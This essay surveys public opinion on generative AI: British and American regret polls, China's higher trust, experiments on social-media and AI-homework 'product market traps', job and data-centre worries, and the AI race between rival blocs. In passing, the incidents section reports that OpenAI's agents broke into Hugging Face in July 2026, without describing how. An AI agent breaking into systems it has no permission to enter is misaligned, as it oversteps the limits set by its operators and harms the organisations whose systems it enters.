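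The clearest sign that people wish AI did not exist comes from Britain, where nearly half of the public would make generative AI disappear if they could do it by clicking their fingers. TechRadar's *It's not just you* reports this finding from YouGov polling. In an April survey described in King's College London's *AI and the Future of Work* (2026), 48 per cent of the public said they would rather avoid AI and 24 per cent called it positive for humanity, though 43 per cent expected to use it.

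It is easy to wish a technology away, and people say it about many technologies. In 2023, 67 per cent of Americans wished they could return to a time before everyone was "plugged in", according to Fortune (2023), although more than 80 per cent of every generation thought it important to keep an open mind about new technology. When the Harris Poll asked young American adults in 2024 which products they wished nobody had invented, about half named X and nearly half named TikTok, but only about a fifth named the smartphone. The British figure for generative AI is closer to those for TikTok and X than to the one for smartphones, although the two polls covered different countries and age groups.

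Many people also distrust the companies developing AI. In April 2025, only 5 per cent of Americans polled by Quinnipiac University (2025) said that AI's developers represented their interests. In a poll of 2,344 British adults that year, 9 per cent trusted technology chief executives to act in the public interest on AI regulation, according to Slashdot's *Most Britons Back Ban on 'Smarter-than-Human' AI Models, Poll Shows*. YouGov found that 47 per cent of Britons would support a tax on AI and 20 per cent would oppose it. Stanford HAI reports that 41 per cent of Americans think federal regulation of AI will not go far enough and 27 per cent think it will go too far.

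### Why people in China are more positive

Attitudes to AI appear much more favourable in China than in the West. The communications firm Edelman polled about 5,000 people in five countries in late 2025. Eighty-seven per cent of its Chinese respondents said they trusted AI, compared with 32 per cent of Americans, 36 per cent of Britons and 39 per cent of Germans. Fifty-four per cent of the Chinese respondents embraced its growing use, compared with 17 per cent of the Americans.

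The polling company Ipsos (2026) surveyed 32 countries for its AI Monitor and found a wider regional divide. It asked whether products and services that use AI made people excited or nervous, and respondents could say yes to both.

| Region | Excited | Nervous |
|---|---|---|
| Asia-Pacific | 64% | 52% |
| Latin America | 56% | 47% |
| Europe | 39% | 50% |
| North America | 29% | 65% |

Sampling may explain part of the gap. Ipsos interviews people online, and its samples in China and several other middle-income countries are more urban, educated and affluent than the general population. Such people are the most likely to gain from AI, so the true gap is probably smaller than the measured one.

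Chinese respondents may also hide their doubts. In a study published in 2024, more than 90 per cent of respondents expressed support for the Communist Party when asked directly, but between 50 and 70 per cent did when the method hid each person's answer. Even if trust in AI were overstated by 40 points, Edelman's Chinese figure would still be 47 per cent, well above the American one. An opinion about AI is also less dangerous to express than one about the party.

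Familiarity does not explain the gap well. Gallup found in 2025 that 71 per cent of Americans who used generative AI daily thought it was just another technological advance, compared with 35 per cent of those who never used it. But people who like AI are more likely to use it, so this doesn't show that use makes people like it. Young Americans use it heavily, but adults under 30 are the most likely to say it will harm society and themselves, according to Axios' *AI optimism fades among young adults* (2026). There is also no good evidence that Chinese people use AI more than Americans do.

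Economic experience probably explains more. Chinese workers' incomes have risen several times over while new technologies spread, whereas many Americans associate automation with closed factories. The International Monetary Fund also estimated in 2024 that AI would affect about 60 per cent of jobs in rich countries and 40 per cent in emerging economies. Neither point explains everything. Latin Americans are nearly as excited about AI as Asians are, despite not having had China's growth, and Europeans are much less nervous about it than North Americans, although their economies are similarly rich.

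Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026) stresses that people bring older attitudes to AI, and views of social media support this. In 2022, before ChatGPT, Pew asked people in 19 countries whether social media had been good or bad for democracy. A median of 57 per cent said good, but 64 per cent of Americans said bad. The Anglosphere countries, including Canada, Australia and Britain, are now all relatively nervous about AI.

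Americans were also the most likely of all the nationalities surveyed to expect AI to make their country's economy worse, according to Ipsos' *Comparing U.S. and global attitudes toward AI*. Since American companies lead the industry, these respondents may doubt that the gains will reach them rather than that AI will raise national output. If so, part of the gap in opinion between China and the United States concerns who benefits from AI more than what it can do. Opinion is changing elsewhere too. In 17 of the 28 countries that Ipsos surveyed in both 2025 and 2026, people became less likely to see more benefits than drawbacks in AI.

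### Using what one would rather nobody had

Heavy use and widespread dislike of a product can both be sincere, as Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) showed for social media in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*. They define a product market trap as a situation in which people choose to use a product, given that others do, but would be better off if nobody used it.

In 2023, researchers ran the experiment with more than 1,000 American college students. They first asked how much money each student would need to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks while everyone else kept using it. They then asked the same question but told students that all the other participants at their university would also receive an offer to quit. Finally, they asked whether students would pay, or would need payment, for all participants at their university, including themselves, to quit.

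The students' answers could have real consequences. In the first step, for example, the researchers might draw a random sum and pay a student to quit only if the student had said that sum was enough, so exaggerating or understating the amount could only hurt the student. The researchers told participants that they would carry out the campus-wide deactivation if they could recruit two-thirds of the students at a university. Bursztyn and colleagues report that participants in the Instagram survey thought this about 45 per cent likely.

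| Current users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Average payment they need to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Average payment they need if others also have an offer to quit | $39 | $37 |
| Average amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would be better off if everyone quit | 60% | 46% |

The difference between quitting alone and quitting together measures what students fear they would lose by being left out. Let V be the payment a user would need to give up the product while others keep it, E the value to that user of the product existing, and N the well-being of someone who stays off it while others use it, with a world without the product counted as zero. Then V = E − N. For TikTok, V is $55 and E is −$24, so N is −$79. On average, TikTok users expected that being the only one without it would be as bad as losing $79, compared with a world that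 had no TikTok. For Instagram the figure is $53. People spend time on a product they would also pay to remove because they want to avoid that loss.

Non-users were also willing to pay, including 83 per cent of those who did not use TikTok. The researchers ran the same experiment on maps apps to check whether students simply disliked technology companies or telephones. People valued the existence of maps apps highly, and only 5 per cent said they would rather live in a world without them.

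This experiment also shows how far an ordinary survey question can mislead. When asked directly, 33 per cent of TikTok users said they would prefer a world without the platform, but 60 per cent valued its existence negatively when money was involved (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026, *Product market traps in social media*). For Instagram, the survey figure was higher than the money-based one, at 57 per cent compared with 46 per cent. Individual answers to the two questions were still strongly related. The British figure for generative AI is therefore good evidence that many people dislike its existence but a poor measure of how many.

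College students are not typical of all users, and a month off is easier to accept than a permanent ban. But the campus-wide deactivation would not have included students' friends at other universities, so the results may understate how much students would pay for a world without these apps.

People may also object more to how often a product changes than to the product itself. In a 2023 draft, Bursztyn and colleagues reported that 91 per cent of iPhone owners would prefer Apple to release a new model every other year instead of every year. They hadn't regretted buying the phone. A worker who has to learn a new AI system every few months may feel the same way.

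### The same trap with AI

The closest study of AI, *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption* (Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues, 2025), concerns homework. It reports experiments with about 2,000 parents of teenagers aged 13 to 18 in the United States, Canada and Britain. Parents said how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription, worth $60, for their child's schoolwork. They answered for four cases, in which 20, 40, 60 or 80 per cent of other teenagers in their state used AI. As with social media, the answers decided whether some parents received the subscription or money.

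Parents would pay $1.83 more for every 10-point rise in the share of other teenagers using AI. They would therefore pay about $11 more, an increase of over 60 per cent, when that share was 80 per cent than when it was 20 per cent, which implies roughly $29 compared with $18. If the same trend continued down to zero, parents would still pay about $14 when no other teenagers used AI. By this rough estimate, pressure to keep up accounts for about half of what parents would pay at 80 per cent.

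The researchers also told half of the parents about a field experiment in which high-school students who had used AI later scored nearly 20 per cent lower in quantitative reasoning when working without it. These parents became much more pessimistic about AI's effects on learning but would pay just as much for it. However, 57 per cent of them preferred that no student be allowed to use AI, compared with 44 per cent of parents who had heard only about benefits. One parent said they allowed AI at home because they feared their child would fall behind.

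ECONtribute's *AI for homework* (2026) says the results have now appeared in the journal *PNAS*, but they do not prove that AI is a trap. The question about a ban involved no money, and parents were not asked to pay to remove AI from every school. The online sample also left out the half of respondents who misunderstood how the payment worked. Still, the study comes closer than any opinion poll to showing that people will buy AI while wishing it did not exist.

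Parents might also accept an alternative to a ban. In the field experiment, the high-school students who did worse had used an ordinary chatbot. Others used a tutor that gave hints instead of answers, which did little or no harm to their later scores. Schools could remove much of the pressure by giving every student such a tutor, since no child would then fall behind without the unrestricted chatbot.

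### What users would need to give AI up

Economists have estimated how much people value AI by asking how much money they would need to stop using it. In 2025, Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson asked Americans to choose between keeping generative AI for a month and giving it up for a payment. The average user needed $98 to give it up, or around $97 billion a year across about 82 million adult users. Stanford's 2026 AI index estimated that the yearly value had reached $172 billion by early 2026 and that the value to the median user had tripled in a year.

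These are large sums for tools that many people use for free, and they are strong evidence against widespread personal regret. But they do not show whether people are glad that AI exists. They correspond to the first row of the social-media table, where TikTok users also wanted a lot of money to quit. An AI user who needs $98 to stop would still prefer a world without AI if living in that world were worth over $98 more to them than being the only person without AI.

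Regret seems more likely for some uses of AI than for others. A job applicant who writes cover letters with AI gains mostly at the expense of other applicants, and once everyone does it, nobody is ahead and employers have more letters to read. Someone who uses AI to understand a tax form gains without hurting anyone, like a driver using a maps app. In the March survey, Quinnipiac University found that 51 per cent of Americans had used AI to look into topics that interested them, 27 per cent for school or work projects, and 20 per cent for medical advice. Much of today's use is therefore probably closer to maps than to TikTok, while the competitive uses are concentrated in schools and offices. Companies can face the same pressure as students, and Chicago Booth's *Parents Worry About Their Kids Using AI* suggests that they may overinvest in AI for fear of falling behind.

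### Jobs, data centres and incidents

Fear of job losses from AI has grown fastest among young Americans. In June 2026, 73 per cent of those under 30 expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next 20 years, up from 61 per cent in 2024, according to Pew Research Center's *Young adults are now just as likely as those 30 to 64*.

The evidence on jobs so far is mixed. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of comparable peers. They found no widespread displacement of workers. A Danish study published in 2025 linked surveys of about 25,000 workers to official pay records and found that AI chatbots had almost no effect on earnings or hours, even in occupations such as programming and accounting. Its data end in 2024, before the most capable AI agents were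 available.

AI may not be the only cause of weaker hiring. Axios notes that remote work and employers' reluctance to train inexperienced staff might also have reduced it. The effects of AI and remote work are hard to separate because the jobs AI can do, such as writing software or answering customers, are often done from home. Young people's anger may fade if the gap closes as companies learn to use junior staff differently. But if a whole generation misses out on entry-level office jobs, its members will have a grievance for decades, whatever happens to average productivity.

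Many people are pessimistic about AI's effect on work but still use it for practical tasks. One worker Fortune (2026) interviewed expected AI to take over most people's jobs and wondered how they would earn a living. He was also asking chatbots how to save for retirement.

AI's energy use is a smaller worry for most people but easier to act on. In a worldwide Ipsos survey, 49 per cent agreed that AI's benefits to society outweighed its environmental costs. In Britain, 48 per cent would oppose a new AI data centre in their area, according to TechRadar. In the United States, opponents outnumber supporters among both Republicans and Democrats (Ipsos' *Artificial Intelligence*). A data centre can raise local demand for electricity and water while most of its benefits go to users and shareholders elsewhere, so people living nearby have good reason to object even if they like AI.

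AI incidents could change public opinion faster than AI's effects on jobs or energy. Pew's latest survey ended on 28 June 2026, about two weeks before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so it doesn't show how Americans reacted. A single incident may affect opinion only briefly if nobody is hurt, but a failure that killed people or shut down a hospital system would be harder to forget.

Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac University found Americans more open to AI in policing and facial recognition than in decisions about jobs, loans or healthcare, perhaps because they see the former as protecting society. They might change their minds if the police misused the technology. The "intelligence curse", in which governments neglect citizens whose work they no longer need, would be harder to detect with a survey, because people may not notice they are losing political influence until they have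 lost it.

The best reason not to regret AI is its use in medicine. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, radiologists who used AI to help read breast scans found 29 per cent more cancers than those working in the usual way, and their reading workload was 44 per cent lower. Final results in January 2026 showed slightly fewer cancers appearing between screenings in the AI group. The trial used image recognition, though, not the generative AI that nearly half of Britons would remove, and a patient may never know that AI played a part. People notice a chatbot in a customer-service queue more than an algorithm that finds a tumour, so public opinion may be more negative than AI's overall record deserves.

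### Nuclear power and social media

Public opinion on a technology can reverse more than once, as it did with nuclear power. Americans turned against it after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and the Chernobyl disaster in 1986. Support later recovered, fell to 44 per cent in Gallup's 2016 poll, and reached 61 per cent by 2025. Reactors had not changed much in those years, but concern about climate change and energy supplies had helped make the alternatives look worse.

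Germany and Austria both gave up nuclear power, but the German public came to regret it after a hostile government made the alternative expensive. Austrians voted by 50.5 to 49.5 per cent in 1978 against opening a finished plant at Zwentendorf, and their opposition hardened after Chernobyl. Austria gets most of its electricity from hydropower, which made giving up nuclear power easier. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, most Germans supported the decision to phase out nuclear power. In 2022, Russia cut off most of its gas to Germany, and electricity became expensive. By the time the last three German reactors closed in April 2023, 59 per cent of respondents to a poll for the broadcaster ARD said the phase-out was wrong.

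Social media is closer to AI in its spread, because billions of people adopted it before anyone had good evidence about its effects. Public opinion in the United States took more than a decade to turn negative. Regret led to new rules but did not reduce use by much. Australia barred children under 16 from holding accounts on the main platforms in December 2025, about twenty years after Facebook appeared. A ban for a whole age group also eases the pressure on individual teenagers to stay online.

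The AI backlash has come faster than the one against social media. Gizmodo's *People Hate AI Even More Than They Hate ICE, Poll Finds* reports a 2026 NBC poll in which 46 per cent of registered American voters had negative feelings about AI and 26 per cent had positive ones, little more than three years after ChatGPT's release. Early hostility could lead to early rules, as the votes on data centres suggest, and if those rules prevented the worst harm, people would have less to regret. But nuclear power had rules from the beginning, and the public still turned against it after an accident.

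### If a rival bloc leads

Rivalry between blocs can produce a result that few people wanted, as in the prisoner's dilemma that RAND researchers use to model the AI race. Most voters in both blocs might prefer that nobody built AI much smarter than humans, yet each government could correctly say that its own voters would rather build it than leave it to the rival. Parents who would ban AI from every school but buy it for their own child face the same problem. Bursztyn and colleagues draw this comparison, noting that countries and companies feel pressure to adopt AI quickly despite serious doubts about the long term. But no authority above the blocs can enforce a ban on them the way a school can on its pupils.

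In the 2025 YouGov poll, 60 per cent of Britons wanted to ban the development of smarter-than-human AI, and 87 per cent wanted developers to prove their systems safe before release. Britain could pass such a ban, but it would not stop work in California or Hangzhou, so most Britons could end up living with a technology they had wanted to ban.

Americans' answers about AI seem to depend heavily on whether the pollster mentions China. When Gallup asked in 2025 about keeping safety and data-security rules even if AI developed more slowly, 80 per cent were in favour and 9 per cent preferred speed. The research company Public First asked Americans to choose between staying at the technological frontier and developing AI responsibly, even if countries like China took the lead. Forty-three per cent chose the frontier and 35 per cent chose responsible development. The polls differed in timing and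 wording, but the contrast suggests that naming a rival can turn a large majority for caution into a minority, which gives politicians who want to build faster a reason to talk about China.

Neither question let respondents choose a world in which both countries held back, which some of the 43 per cent might have preferred. A pollster could find out by asking Americans and Chinese to rank four outcomes: both build, neither builds, only their own country builds, and only the other country builds. If most people in both countries put "neither" first, their governments would have stronger grounds for a verified agreement. Without such an agreement, the argument that slowing down would give China the lead remains politically strong, whatever the size of that lead.

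The argument is also partly self-fulfilling. If Washington builds faster because it expects Beijing to race, Beijing has more reason to race, even if it had planned to focus on spreading ordinary AI through its economy. People could later regret the race if they learn that the other side had been less committed to it than their leaders said.

A public on the losing side might regret falling behind instead. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, Americans demanded more science, and within a year Congress had created NASA and funded more science teaching. If China used a clear lead in AI to pressure the United States, voters who had rejected data centres in 2026 might regret it, as many Germans regretted closing their reactors. They would probably blame politicians and companies before themselves. Such regret could lead to hurried decisions, including a government takeover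 of AI development with weak safeguards.

Americans would not necessarily regret losing the lead, however. If the rival bloc took it by selling good AI cheaply, most American consumers would benefit, as they did from cheap Chinese electronics. Workers and shareholders in American technology companies would lose out, along with the towns that depend on those companies. National regret on the scale of that after Sputnik in 1957 would probably need a visible humiliation, such as a successful cyberattack or a threat to cut off access.

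People on the winning side could also come to regret AI, and their regret might be harder to detect. In RAND's "Authoritarian Advantage", the Chinese state leads partly because AI helps it watch its people and suppress dissent. Citizens who came to regret this would risk punishment for telling a pollster, so high approval in surveys would become weaker evidence of their real opinion as surveillance improved.

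In countries outside both blocs, regret seems most likely to take the form of resentment over control, whichever side leads. Pew Research Center (2025) asked people in 25 countries whom they trusted to regulate AI. A median of 53 per cent trusted the European Union, 37 per cent the United States and 27 per cent China, according to Stanford HAI. The EU has the fewest leading models of the three to regulate at home.
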